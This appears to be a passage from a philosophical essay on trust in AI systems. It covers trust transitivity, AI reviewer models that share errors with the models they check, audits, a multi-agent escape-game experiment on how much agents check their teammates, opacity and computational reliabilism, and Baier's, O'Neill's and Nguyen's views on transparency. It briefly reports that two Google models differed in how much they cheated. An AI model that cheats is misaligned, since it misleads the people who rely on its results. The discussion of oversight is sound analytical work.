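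These rules are stipulated rather than measured. *Trust Transitivity and Conditional Belief Reasoning* calls every proposed operator for transitive trust ad hoc and argues that simple ones will predict human trust poorly. Jøsang, Ivanovska and Muller (2015), in *Trust Revision for Conflicting Sources*, admit that no benchmark exists for testing such models and that the value of long chains is debatable. The discounting rule is still a useful reminder that a recommendation should usually carry less weight than the recommender's own experience.

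### When the links share a source of error

The rule also assumes that the opinions in a chain are independent. In an example from Jøsang and colleagues, Alice's friends all tell her that tomorrow will be sunny, but they got this from the same weather forecast, so she might as well have asked only one of them. In a larger example, one person with a belief of 0.7 in some claim passes it on to six others, who also recommend it to one another. If the last of them treats all these recommendations as independent, that person ends up with a belief of 0.76, higher than the original. If that person counted only the original source, the belief would be 0.49.

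Shared errors cause a different problem when one AI model reviews another built on the same base model. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 medical questions and gets 900 right. A reviewing model judges each answer and is also right 900 times. The table compares a reviewer whose mistakes are unrelated to the assistant's with one that errs on many of the same questions.

| Reviewer | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Share of approved answers that are wrong |
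|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated mistakes | 810 | 10 | 1.2% |
| Shared mistakes | 864 | 64 | 6.9% |

Approval by the unrelated reviewer cuts the chance of error from 10% to about 1%, while approval by the related one leaves most of the risk. The discounting rule gives the same result for both because it represents each reviewer by the same figure of 0.9. It also assumes that when a recommender fails, the user learns nothing and can go back to the base rate. But a related reviewer tends to fail when the assistant is wrong, so the base rate is too optimistic in those cases.

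Leading models from different companies also share many of their errors, so a reviewer from another company may still make the same errors as the assistant. A user would learn more from the share of the assistant's known mistakes that the reviewer catches than from the reviewer's overall accuracy.

### What a maker's reputation can pass on

In *Who to Trust, How and Why*, Duenser and Douglas (2023) distinguish trust in a technology from trust in its supplier. People may use a product while distrusting the company behind it because they have seen the product work, accept the regulations it complies with, or must use it at work. Such cases are hard to describe on the maker-based account, which treats trust in a product as trust in its maker.

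A company's reputation is most useful before anyone has much experience of a new product. Jøsang and colleagues describe a stranger who arrives in a town known for its honest citizens and asks the first person they meet to recommend a car mechanic. Under the ordinary discounting rule, the stranger has no reason to listen, because they have no evidence about this particular person. Another version uses the town's reputation as a base rate. But if the base rate is 99%, the stranger will become almost certain of whatever this person says with confidence. Jøsang and colleagues therefore suggest using this version only for the last link in a chain.

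A developer's reputation can help people predict what it does for all its products, such as how thoroughly it tests them and whether it admits faults. It is weaker evidence of how a particular model will behave. For example, two Google models differed greatly in how much they cheated.

*Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess, 2026) gives a reason for this limit, using Promise Theory, a theory of how independent agents cooperate. The theory's basic rule is that "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent but itself". If an AI system counts as an agent, its maker can promise to test it and repair its faults, but not that its next answer will be right. Burgess concludes that users are responsible for their own use of a system and that blaming a chatbot for a bad answer does not help, though the paper treats moral blame as a separate question. This advice is sensible for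 someone who can choose another product or keep a backup, but less fair to a patient whose hospital chose the system.

### What an audit can pass on

An audit can reduce the need to trust the maker, and sometimes the need to trust the auditor as well. In an example from Christianson, Bob issues a security certificate after relying on Carol to run the required tests. Alice relies on Carol too, but does not have to trust her, because the tests are public and Alice can repeat them herself or ask someone she trusts to do so.

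AI auditors cannot always offer this, because some, like Gray Swan, keep their test questions private. Users then have to trust that the auditor chose suitable questions and marked the answers fairly. An auditor could reduce this problem by publishing a sample of the questions and letting a second auditor repeat the rest in private.

Even a perfect audit covers only the version and tasks that the auditor tested. It can provide a measurement, such as a 2% error rate on medical questions, but someone still has to decide whether that rate is low enough for a particular patient. An auditor who mainly reviews the developer's own test results adds less assurance than one who runs new tests, because the auditor's and developer's opinions rest on the same evidence.

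If AI auditors accepted one another's certificates, one careless auditor could undermine certificates that users had obtained from careful ones. Christianson describes this kind of dependence in a hierarchy of authorities that confirm which encryption key belongs to whom. To get a distant person's key, a user relies on a local authority, which relies on a central one, which relies on another local authority, so everyone ends up having to trust every authority in the hierarchy.

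Checks can also create new dangers. In another of Christianson's examples, a warehouse protects a secure area with a keypad and then installs cameras in case someone tampers with the keypad. A thief who finds an old recording can watch an employee type in the code. Similarly, if a company keeps users' medical conversations for an auditor to inspect, attackers could steal them.

### Chains of coding agents

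AI agents increasingly rely on one another's work without a person checking each step. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary project in which ChatGPT plans a program, Claude writes the requirements, Claude Code designs it, GitHub Copilot writes the code, and two other agents review and test it. A developer who approves the design and never rereads it still relies on Claude Code, because Copilot builds on that design. The title refers to Ken Thompson's point that anyone who runs a program also relies on the tools that built it, which they usually cannot inspect.

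V and colleagues point out that an assumption may be harmless while agents are discussing a design, but much harder to remove once other agents have written code that depends on it. Their paper is conceptual and does not measure how often this happens, but their example shows why testing each agent separately is not enough. A reviewing agent with an excellent record on ordinary code may accept a faulty requirement because every later file is consistent with it.

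### An experiment on trust between agents

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured how agents treat their teammates by making them pay to check each other's work. (This is Yujiao Chen, not the author of the 2021 paper on trust-engineering.) Four agents, A to D, need a four-part password to escape from a room. Each knows the answer to one puzzle, which gives one part. For the other parts, it sees only the names of agents that have endorsed an answer. In each round, an agent can do one of three things:

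- pass;
- pay one of its four coins to see another puzzle and solve it;
- submit a password.

A correct password frees everyone still alive, while a wrong one kills the agent that submitted it. If nobody submits a password, the game eliminates one agent at random. Agents that escape keep their remaining coins.

In each run, A, B and C used the same language model, while D followed a script that made it right or wrong in particular games. The agents carried a summary of earlier games into the next one. Chen compared them with agents that had no memory of earlier games, and interpreted a drop in checking as trust. This comparison separates the effect of experience from a model's general caution. The table gives the average number of checks per game, counting only games in which D was right.

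| Model | No memory | D always right | D wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

With a reliable D, the four more capable models cut their checks by about 60% to 85%. GPT-5.4 mini cut them less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly at all. When D was right for three games and then wrong for two, Opus averaged 2.51 checks per game and Sonnet 2.87, well above their levels with a reliable D. Checking usually fell again once D was answering correctly again, but for most models it did not return to the level for a reliable D within the 11 games. The samples were small, with five runs per model for the reliable D and ten for each pattern of failures. Newer models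 may behave differently.

### Wariness of the whole team

After one early failure, GPT-5.1 raised the share of its checks aimed at agent D from 7% to 48%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro raised its share from 3% to 28%. Chen reports that Opus and Sonnet instead became wary of the whole team, including agents that had made no mistakes. Only about a quarter of their checks went to D, as when they had no memory.

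The evidence for this is better for Opus than for Sonnet. After one early failure, Sonnet made as many checks as it did when D was always right, and about the same share of them were on D. Opus made more checks after the failure, and roughly half of the extra checks were on teammates other than D.

This resembles the spread of distrust among people who read about one bad algorithm, but it may have a simpler explanation. The agents never saw D give a wrong answer. When an agent died after submitting a password, the others learned that some part was wrong, but not necessarily which. Checking everyone is reasonable until there is enough evidence to identify the source of the error. After D failed in the first two games, both models directed more than half of their checks at D.

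The timing of D's failures also affected whom the agents checked, though the total number of checks barely changed. When the two failures came in games 1 and 5 instead of in a row, the share of checks aimed at D was 37% for Opus and 24% for Sonnet. Chen suggests that two failures in a row are easier to summarise as "D is unreliable". They are also better evidence of a lasting fault than two isolated slips.

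Chen also found that GPT-5.1 kept the most coins under every pattern of failures, while Gemini 2.5 Flash kept the fewest. Under the patterns with failures, 99% of the deaths among Flash agents happened because nobody submitted a password. These results do not show that forming trust improves performance. With a reliable D, GPT-5.4 mini kept 3.44 coins per game, more than Opus (3.39) or Sonnet (3.08), although it reduced its checking much less because it had never checked much. The game also penalises delay severely, which favours agents that check little. In a hospital where waiting an hour is safe but a wrong dose is dangerous, constant checking could be better.

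### Whether the agents trust each other

On the accounts that say trust requires good will, commitment or responsibility, these agents rely on each other but do not trust each other. D follows a script, so it cannot care that the others depend on it, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the others regard its mistakes as betrayals.

Their behaviour fits Taddeo's e-trust much better, since an agent that finds a teammate reliable stops supervising it. Chen uses "trust" in a similarly limited sense and makes no claim about the models' internal states. Critics of the calculated accounts would call this reliance rather than trust.

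Nguyen's unquestioning attitude is harder to rule out. An agent that no longer checks D might have stopped asking whether D is right. But one Opus agent gave the team's perfect record in games 3 to 10 as its reason for not checking, which suggests it had considered the question and answered it. Researchers could test this by giving agents a weak sign of trouble, such as a slightly unusual endorsement, after a long run of successes. An agent with the unquestioning attitude should tend to ignore the sign, while one that recalculates each time should check a little more.

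The experiment also does not show whether these agents pass trust on. When B endorses D's answer, A learns that B solved D's puzzle and got the same answer, so A could accept D's answer on B's word. But Chen varied only D's reliability, and B always ran on the same model as A. To measure transitivity, researchers would have to vary how often B endorses wrong answers and see whether A stops accepting B's endorsements while still relying on B's own answers.

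## Whether opacity rules out justified trust

An agent in Chen's escape game could pay a coin to solve a teammate's puzzle itself. People often lack that option with AI systems because they ask questions they could not answer themselves. They could instead examine how the system reached its answer, but even experts with full access usually cannot work this out for a neural network. Some philosophers conclude that nobody can justifiably trust such a system, while others think good evidence of its reliability is enough.

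### What makes a process opaque

Paul Humphreys defined a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know everything about it that matters to justifying its result. The same program can therefore be opaque to its users but not to its programmer. Opacity is *essential*, as in Koskinen's argument, when the person could never remove it by learning.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, treat the relevant parts of a process as steps in an argument for its result. People may lack access to the steps because the computer discards them too quickly, or they may have access but not enough time to check every step. Someone who knows how a processor's circuits work can justify each step of a short program that displays "hello world", so the program is not opaque to them. But in a longer calculation, a person who checked one multiplication a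 second, without sleeping, would need almost 32 years to check a billion.

Durán and Formanek take "impossible" to mean impossible for beings with human lifespans and minds, since checking a billion steps is not logically impossible. On this reading, most computation in science is essentially opaque. Crooked Timber (2026) gives the example of Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate results by repeated random sampling. Physicists used some that were inscrutable in practice. If essential opacity were enough to rule out justified belief, it would do so for much of ordinary science as well as for AI.

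### Creel's three kinds of transparency

Humphreys described opaque processes as too fast and complex for people to follow. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, replies that speed is not the problem, because people can examine a record of the calculation afterwards. Following one input to one output is not enough either, since a program may have some simple paths and many that nobody understands. Creel distinguishes three things a person might know about a system:

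- **Functional transparency** is knowing the algorithm, the general rules that turn inputs into outputs. Climate models can lose it when programmers add "kludges", patches that make the model work but have no basis in theory.
- **Structural transparency** is knowing how the code carries out the algorithm. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same model in two standard software packages and discovered coding errors that other cosmologists had not noticed.
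- **Run transparency** is knowing what happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. Cosmic rays can corrupt the data of telescopes carried by balloons, and nobody could discover this by reading the code.

A person can have any one of these without the others. Most users of a commercial assistant have none of them. A company could publish its code and still leave users without run transparency if it did not tell them which version of the model answered their question.

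### Why visible weights are not enough

Creel illustrates the opacity of neural networks by starting with a perceptron, a very simple network from 1958. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the results, and answers 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Anyone who can see the weights and the threshold can work out the rule the perceptron follows. For example, a perceptron might have two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and two weights of 1. If the threshold is 1.5, it answers 1 only if both inputs are 1. If the threshold is 0.5, it answers 1 if at least one input is 1.

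A deep network combines thousands or more of these units, many of them more complicated. Given the weights and an image, a person could in principle calculate how a small network will classify the image. They still would not know what rule the network follows, how much each unit contributed, or why another network classifies the same image differently. The developers know the training algorithm but not the algorithm the network learned, so they lack what Creel calls functional transparency. *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* similarly says that an expert could troubleshoot ChatGPT's code but could not interpret its thousands of weights and billions of calculations.

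Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider considered using deep learning to help decide which particle collisions to keep, about 100 out of 600 million a second. Some called the change "a nightmare", because they could not check why the system had found a collision uninteresting. An accuracy figure would give them reason to trust the system on the kinds of collision in the test data, but much less reason to trust it on a kind that nobody had thought to include, which might be the most interesting.

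### Von Eschenbach's argument

Von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, argues that trust requires transparency. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have good reason to trust someone with a task only if they have good reason to believe that the other is competent and will act on their behalf.
2. Acting on someone's behalf includes doing the task in a way, and for reasons, that fit their interests and values.
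3. To have good reason to expect this, people need some insight into how and why the other does the task.
4. Deep learning systems do not provide this insight.
5. So trust in these systems is not justified, however reliable they are.

The second premise rests on an example. An investor committed to fighting climate change gives money to a broker, who knows about this commitment but invests the money in coal. The broker is competent, earns the investor a good return and steals nothing, but the investor could still reasonably feel betrayed.

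To support the fourth premise, von Eschenbach describes Deep Patient, a network trained on the medical records of 700,000 people. It predicted conditions such as diabetes and schizophrenia better than simpler algorithms, but its developers could not tell patients which factors had led to a prediction.

Von Eschenbach compares trusting an AI system to trusting a doctor. Patients need reasons for the particular decision, which show that the doctor is competent and has their interests in mind. They don't need to know how the doctor's brain works, or all the biology behind a treatment. An AI system would have to supply comparable reasons, but people wouldn't need to understand every weight in it.

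The third premise is the weakest. The investor can discover the betrayal by reading a list of shares, without knowing how the broker thinks. If the task changes from "invest my money" to "invest my money profitably and not in fossil fuels", a record of past investments is evidence about both parts of it. Von Eschenbach's own example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes, also counts against the premise. Journalists at ProPublica found evidence of racial bias by comparing its predictions with what offenders later did. Other researchers have disputed their conclusion, but the disagreement is about how to interpret the results.

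People need evidence about how a system treats their values, and some of it can come from outcomes, but somebody has to know which outcomes to check. An investor who looks only at returns won't discover that the money is invested in coal. Transparency has an advantage here, because the reasons for a decision can reveal a problem that nobody thought to test for.

### Trusting the surrounding system

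Von Eschenbach proposes trusting the whole social and technical system around an AI tool. In a hospital, that system includes doctors, technicians, administrators and the tool's designers, who all share the aim of treating disease. A patient trusts the doctor, who trusts a technician, who can presumably understand explanations of the tool's output. The tool remains opaque to the patient, but it is not the only decision-maker.

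The proposal depends heavily on that "presumably". If the technician knows only that the tool did well in tests, nobody in the hospital has the reasons that von Eschenbach's argument requires, and the chain ends in what Koskinen calls blind reliance. The proposal works better if the people in the chain can discover and correct the tool's mistakes by other means, such as a biopsy. The patient's trust then has a good basis even if no one can explain the tool.

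According to von Eschenbach, how far trust can transfer is an open question. If a patient trusts a hospital because it tests its tools and corrects its mistakes, some of that trust could reasonably carry over to a new tool that the hospital introduces in the same way. The same trust would not be justified if a careless hospital used the tool.

### Mitchell's reply and the opacity of human minds

In *Trust and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mitchell (2025) argues that the opacity of AI systems should not entirely prevent people from trusting them. Mitchell accepts that hardly anyone can completely understand how an AI system works, and that people can neither reliably predict what it will do nor easily examine what it did. The conclusion is modest because it leaves every other objection to trusting AI in place, including that machines lack good will.

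A common argument for this conclusion, which Peters also uses, is that human minds are opaque too. According to *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* (2021), people are generally unaware of their implicit attitudes, and they cannot tell from their conscious thoughts how those thoughts arose. A doctor who senses that a patient is seriously ill may be unable to explain why, yet colleagues who have seen the doctor's hunches turn out right will take the next one seriously. If opacity ruled out justified trust, they would be wrong to trust that hunch.

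Von Eschenbach could reply that people trust each other because of the reasons they give, not because they understand each other's brains. Warwick Business School uses a similar observation to defend trust in AI. If AI systems can justify themselves, respond to criticism and stay consistent in something like the way people do, their opacity may matter less. A language model can produce justifications, but they may not describe what led to its answer, and a user who cannot judge the subject may find a bad justification as convincing as a good one.

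The comparison with human minds refutes the claim that trust always requires knowledge of inner workings, but it is less helpful when a person or system faces something new. Colleagues who rely on the doctor's hunches also know a good deal about doctors, such as what they learn in training and which illnesses they tend to confuse, so they can guess where the hunches will be less reliable. Such guesses are risky for AI systems because these systems make strange errors. People can therefore have far better reasons for their predictions about a doctor than about an AI system, even if both are equally opaque.

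Baron holds that people can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if they have a sound inductive basis, meaning good evidence from past cases. Fan thinks that opacity rules out appropriate trust. In *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Robertson (2025) argues that Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows. Even if Baron is right, we still need an account of what makes the inductive basis sound, and computational reliabilism is the most developed attempt to provide one.

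### The four sources of computational reliabilism

In the 2018 version, Durán and Formanek apply process reliabilism to computer simulations. They add that researchers who call a simulation reliable must give reasons, and that their methods of checking must also be reliable. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated might start from randomly placed households, and nobody should trust the results if its random number generator is faulty. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of checks ends.

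They give four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

1. **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program correctly solves the equations it is supposed to solve. Validation compares its results with measurements of the world.
2. **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build several different models and see whether they agree. Two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of which represented individual people, agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak. The less detailed one predicted that 5 to 10% more of the population would catch the disease, and the researchers could trace this to its assumption that people mix evenly.
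3. **A history of successes and failures.** Programmers keep techniques that have worked and drop those that have not. One notorious failure was Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose inadequately tested software gave patients overdoses.
4. **Expert knowledge.** Experts choose the assumptions and judge whether a result is plausible. Durán and Formanek consider this a rather weak source by itself, but an important one in climate science, where data for validation are scarce.

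Not all of these carry over easily to neural networks. Developers can verify that a network's code does the intended arithmetic, but tasks such as recognising a tumour usually have no equations against which to check what the network has learned. Robustness analysis requires models that differ enough for their agreement to be informative. The epidemic simulations differed enough, but leading language models share so many errors that their agreement may add little evidence. Justified trust in a neural network therefore has to rest mostly on validation and past performance.

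Durán and Formanek also warn that a method that has succeeded in one domain can become unreliable when researchers move it to a completely different one. A technique's history is therefore evidence about similar uses, but someone has to judge which uses are similar, and computational reliabilism provides no rule for doing so.

### The network that claimed to recognise criminals

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning and replaces the four sources with three types of reliability indicator. The first is technical performance, which includes accuracy, good data and sound testing. The second is scientific practice, meaning how well the system incorporates established concepts, theories and expertise. The third is social and covers how researchers debate the system's results, try to replicate them, and decide how much error to tolerate. The older sources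 mostly reappear under the first two types.

Durán's main example is again the network that supposedly identified criminals from their faces, which Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, including about 1,120 of people with no convictions, and reported a score of 0.954. This score is the area under a curve that compares correct detections with false alarms. It means that, given one random photograph from each group, the network will rate the criminal's face as more criminal about 95% of the time. Durán mistakenly takes it to mean that the network was right about 95% of the time.

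Wu and Zhang also retrained the network on the same photographs with random labels. Its accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as guessing. This is good evidence that the original network had found a real difference between the two sets of photographs, but not that the difference had anything to do with crime. Wu and Zhang tried to rule out lighting, clothing and similar causes, but the two sets could have differed in ways they did not consider.

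Durán considers the network unreliable despite its score because it has no theory of crime behind it and so lacks the second type of indicator. Durán compares it to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of the planets well but was wrong about how they move. Durán also thinks that examining the network's workings would not help, because this would show which facial features led to the label "criminal" but not whether they were a good reason for it.

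In a footnote, however, Durán concedes that defenders of transparency could use an explanation to show that the network had ignored everything scientifically relevant. This is a larger concession than it seems, because seeing that a network relies on the curve of someone's mouth gives us a strong reason to distrust it. Transparency would therefore have helped to expose the fault Durán objects to.

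Another, simpler objection to using the network requires no theory of crime. Suppose it really did classify 95% of criminals and 95% of innocent people correctly, and police used it on 10,000 people, of whom 100 were criminals. It would flag 95 criminals and 495 innocent people, so about 84% of the people it flagged would be innocent. About two in five of Wu and Zhang's photographs were of criminals, and a good score on those photographs is a poor guide to how well the network would work in a population where criminals are rare.

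Durán's positive example is BenevolentAI, which searched biomedical research and proposed baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for covid-19. It used known relationships between genes, diseases and drugs, so researchers could connect its proposal to existing knowledge. They could also debate the proposal, as when Favalli and colleagues warned that the drug might weaken some patients' defences against other viruses, and the team behind the proposal accepted limits on its use.

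A network that discovers a genuine pattern unknown to science will do badly on the second type of indicator, because no existing theory supports the pattern. Durán allows that researchers can accept such a result after clinical trials, but then the trials justify the belief and the network has only supplied the hypothesis.

Durán also describes some systems as only *locally* reliable. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments and had some success in the United States, although Durán notes reports that the company exaggerated it. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched local doctors' best judgement. This shows that success in one place had not given hospitals elsewhere enough reason to adopt the system. It doesn't prove that the recommendations were mistaken, because doctors can be wrong and treatment may reasonably vary between countries.

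### Objections to computational reliabilism

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, accept much of the theory but argue that it assesses the wrong thing, because a belief based on a computer's output comes from the computer and a person together. If a rescue robot's screen reads "door, 100%", an inexperienced operator may feel certain that there is a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will look again. So the same output can be part of a reliable process for one person and an unreliable one for another.

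This objection is convincing, and it matters for transfer. Even if an assistant were equally accurate at grammar and medicine, a user who could catch its mistakes only in grammar would end up with less reliable beliefs about medicine than about grammar.

Schmidt and Blatt also complain that Durán and Formanek never say how often a process must be right to count as reliable. They suggest that the standard depends on the stakes. Someone who remembers that a bank opens on Saturdays may know this well enough when a mistake would mean a small fine, but not when it would be disastrous. Philosophers who deny that stakes can affect what a person knows could still agree that higher stakes call for better evidence before acting, which is all a user needs. This fits with Durán and Jongsma's (2021) claim in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that a doctor who is justified in believing a system's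 result must still consider whether acting on it is right for the patient.

Another objection is that reliabilists cannot avoid transparency entirely. Schmidt and Blatt cite Ramón Alvarado, who argues that people need some information about a system's workings to know what kinds of errors to expect. Schmidt and Blatt propose that developers give independent certifiers a "construction model" that lists the system's main parts, the problems its developers foresee and what they have done about them. For instance, the rescue robot's radiation map works for solid sources but not for a contaminated room. A police officer who learns this in training knows when to distrust the map. Testing the map on solid sources alone would not have revealed the problem. In Creel's terms, a construction model offers some structural transparency, but it can leave the rules a network has learned as obscure as before.

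Other critics question how well the theory fits real engineering. Pawlowski and Barman point out that attackers may look for inputs that make a system fail, so ordinary robustness tests may not be enough. *On misconceptions in the ethical assessment of medical AI*, a response to Durán and Jongsma, argues that they misdescribe machine learning and ignore methods that engineers already use where safety is critical.

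A more basic problem, which Durán admits, is that the theory has no method for weighing the indicators when they conflict. The criminal-faces network is an easy case because almost everyone already rejects its conclusion. A network that predicted a disease equally well, with equally little theory behind it, would be much harder to judge, and two careful researchers could apply the theory and disagree.

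### What opacity costs

If von Eschenbach is right, opacity prevents people from justifiably trusting the AI system itself, though they can still rely on it and trust those who manage it. This matters most for people who use a system alone, such as someone who asks an assistant about a rash with no doctor or technician involved. On Mitchell's view, even that person's trust could be justified, but the evidence for it must come from something other than the system's workings.

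Under computational reliabilism, justifying trust in an opaque system takes extra work. Developers have to test the system more widely, researchers have to compare its results with other knowledge, and certifiers have to check both. Much of this work must be repeated when the system, its users or its task changes.

An opaque system has to be tested again on new kinds of cases because users can't see how it works and judge from that whether its success will continue. Suppose two grammar checkers have each made 392 good corrections out of 400 in ordinary emails. One follows rules that the user can read, including one about commas after introductory clauses, and the other is a neural network. Their records are equally good evidence about the next ordinary email. But the user can see that the comma rule applies to legal letters too, and that it would spoil a poem that leaves out commas on purpose.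 To learn the same about the network, the user would have to try it on letters and poems.

Being able to read a system's rules helps only if someone checks them. The engineers who reused Ariane 4's guidance software on Ariane 5 could have compared its 16-bit limit with the new rocket's planned speed. A hospital that adopts a neural network from another country has no comparable line of code to check, but it can test the network on its own patients or find out how often similar networks have stayed accurate after such a move.

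## Whether the grounds of trust can be laid open

A hospital that has tested an opaque network on its own patients can publish the results to show them why it relies on the network. But the patients may not know that the network's maker gives the hospital a discount, or realise that they believe the diagnosis mainly because the doctor sounds confident. Annette Baier tests whether trust is sound by asking what would happen if facts like these came out.

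### Baier's test

Baier's main example is an old-fashioned marriage in which a husband leaves the care of the children to his wife. He may be relying on her love for them, or on her fear of losing them if she displeases him. She may be relying on his good will, or on his failure to notice when she ignores his wishes. Baier asks what would happen if each knew what the other was relying on. Love would survive that knowledge and might even grow stronger. But a wife who realised her husband was counting on her fear would try to become less vulnerable to him, and a husband who realised his wife was counting on his inattention would start paying attention. In Baier's view, trust is morally bad to the extent that either person relies on a quality in the other that would weaken if the other knew it was being relied on.

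The couple can pass the test without telling each other their reasons, as long as their trust could survive if they did. Baier also expects the verdict to vary with the context. People trust strangers not to rob them partly because robbers fear prison, and everyone can know this without harm.

Because the test is about motives, people can pass it and still be wrong about the facts. An honest company and its users might openly share a mistaken belief that an assistant is accurate. Baier also worried that the test covers only two people at a time, although their other relationships affect how far they can trust each other. This is a serious limitation for AI, since a patient may depend on a developer, an auditor and a hospital at once.

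### Accuracy, friendliness and profit

The test is easiest to apply to the user and the company, because it is unclear whether an AI assistant has any motives that knowledge could weaken. Suppose the user trusts the assistant because it is accurate. This trust passes the test, because a company that finds this out has a reason to keep the assistant accurate, and the user has no reason to object if the company is counting on accuracy to keep its customers.

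Trust that depends on the assistant's friendly manner does worse. A company that knows about this trust can make the assistant friendlier without improving its answers. A user who learns that the company is counting on friendliness to discourage checking will probably start to check. This trust fails the test even if the answers are excellent, though the user could then find a better reason to trust the assistant.

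The user might also trust the assistant because its maker profits from repeat use and so has a reason to avoid bad answers. This reason passes the test for grammar, where users notice bad answers and can cancel the subscription. It can fail for medical advice, because patients may not notice bad advice and the company could keep them by reassuring them instead. The company would then be relying on their ignorance, as the wife relied on her husband's inattention.

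### Why checking seems to conflict with trust

In a 1992 article quoted in ELCA's *The Moral Weight of Trust*, Baier wrote that people can trust others only when they have "limited knowledge" of them, and usually even less control over them. On this view, an all-knowing and all-powerful God could not trust anyone. O'Neill (2002) similarly argues in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* that people who have guarantees or proofs do not need trust. If so, transparency seems to make trust unnecessary by letting people check for themselves. And if trust is an unquestioning attitude, as Nguyen holds, people suspend trust whenever they check.

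However, as in science, checks reduce the need for trust without removing it. O'Neill points out that somebody still has to trust the auditors and the police.

People often do not want to watch something constantly, but only to be able to look when it disappoints or puzzles them, according to Cardiff University's *Opacity and trust in institutions*. A climber can inspect a rope in the evening and climb the next day without thinking about it. In *Varieties of Transparency*, Andrada, Clowes and Smart make a related distinction between seeing *into* a technology and seeing *through* it, as skilled users do when they attend to the task and not the tool. They argue that designers of AI systems should consider both. A writer could read an assistant's test results before subscribing and then think only about the letter they are writing.

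Checking answers only when they seem wrong works well for grammar but badly for medical advice, where a wrong answer may look right. Random checks are safer, but they can be slow to find mistakes. Suppose an assistant starts getting one in ten medical answers wrong, and a user has a pharmacist check a random one in ten. On average, the assistant will give about 100 answers before the pharmacist finds a mistake. If 50 users pooled their checks, they would find one after each user had received about two answers.

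Because inspection can damage even sound trust, Baier suggested applying the test only where people already feel some distrust, and admitted that this was a risky bet that the arrangements they live under are just. There is less reason to take that bet with an AI system, because checking an assistant's punctuation offends nobody, while a friend may be hurt to discover that someone has been checking up on them.

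### O'Neill's case for intelligent accountability

O'Neill argues that publishing more information often does little to help people decide whom to trust. The main problem is deception rather than secrecy, since doctors and close relatives keep many things private without losing anyone's trust. Publication can even encourage deception. For example, employers who know that others will read their references may write something bland instead of honest.

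On this view, people need to be able to trace a particular claim to its source and question it. Finding the same claim in many places is no substitute, because the sources may have copied one another. O'Neill compares relying on such repetition to reading extra copies of the same newspaper. A company that publishes hundreds of pages of test results may therefore help a patient less than one that gives a single error rate for questions about combining medicines, explains who measured it, and answers questions about the method.

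O'Neill also criticises the targets that the British government set for schools, hospitals and the police. Officials chose these measures partly because the data were easy to collect, and the measures gave people bad incentives. For example, a school could improve its results by choosing an easier examination, even if the course was worse. O'Neill would replace much of this with "intelligent accountability", in which institutions explain their successes and failures to people who have enough time and experience to judge them and who report independently on what they find.

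One of the arguments for this proposal is weak. O'Neill treats opinion polls that show falling trust as a sign that the existing methods have failed, but also argues that such polls are poor evidence of trust, since people who say they distrust water companies still drink tap water. Even if trust has fallen, the cause may be something other than these methods, or disclosure may have revealed real faults. The argument about incentives is more convincing because it does not depend on the polls.

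### Nguyen's argument that transparency can distort expert work

Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, argues that O'Neill underestimates the harm. The argument concerns cases where experts must open their work to assessment by the public:

1. Transparency requires these experts to justify their actions to non-experts.
2. Non-experts cannot assess many of the experts' real reasons.
3. Experts therefore come under pressure to give reasons that non-experts can assess.
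4. This pressure distorts what experts say and do.

The second premise is plausible because expertise often includes trained perception. An experienced paediatrician can tell at a glance that a baby is seriously ill, from its skin, movements and eye contact, without being able to state a rule for doing so. If doctors were allowed to act only on reasons that anyone could follow, they would have to reason more like beginners.

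Nguyen distinguishes several ways experts might respond to demands for transparency. They may invent a public justification for what they were going to do anyway, which is the deception that worried O'Neill. They may take only actions they can defend in public. Or they may adopt the public measure as their own goal. For example, members of the US Congress criticised a national arts agency because plays it had funded sold too few tickets. The agency could have considered only plays that would sell reasonably well and chosen the best of those. If it had instead chosen plays *for* their ticket sales, it would have stopped using its judgement of art.

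Simple measures can mislead. In its reports on sex trafficking, the US State Department judged countries partly by how many traffickers they arrested and convicted. A country that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty would have fewer traffickers to convict, so it would look worse on this measure.

Transparency also exposes corruption and bias, so Nguyen does not conclude that it is always bad. It does less harm where non-experts can recognise success, as they can when a bridge stays up. Nguyen thinks transparency is especially justified for COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, because its developers had to choose between different ideas of fairness, and their expertise in machine learning did not make them experts on fairness.

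The argument is about human experts, so it applies to the people who build and audit AI systems. If customers choose assistants by one published score, developers have a reason to raise that score and neglect other things users need. A similar problem could affect the systems themselves. If a company trained an assistant to give only advice that users found easy to follow, the assistant might stop giving some good advice that is hard to explain.

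### Letting experts inspect on others' behalf

Nguyen agrees that this distortion is smaller when experts inspect the work, because another paediatrician is more likely than a member of the public to understand why a colleague was worried about a baby. But the public then has to trust the inspectors, who may become too close to the people they inspect. For example, regulators may hope for well-paid jobs in the industry they regulate. If the public instead demands simple justifications from the inspectors, the inspectors' work is distorted in the same way.

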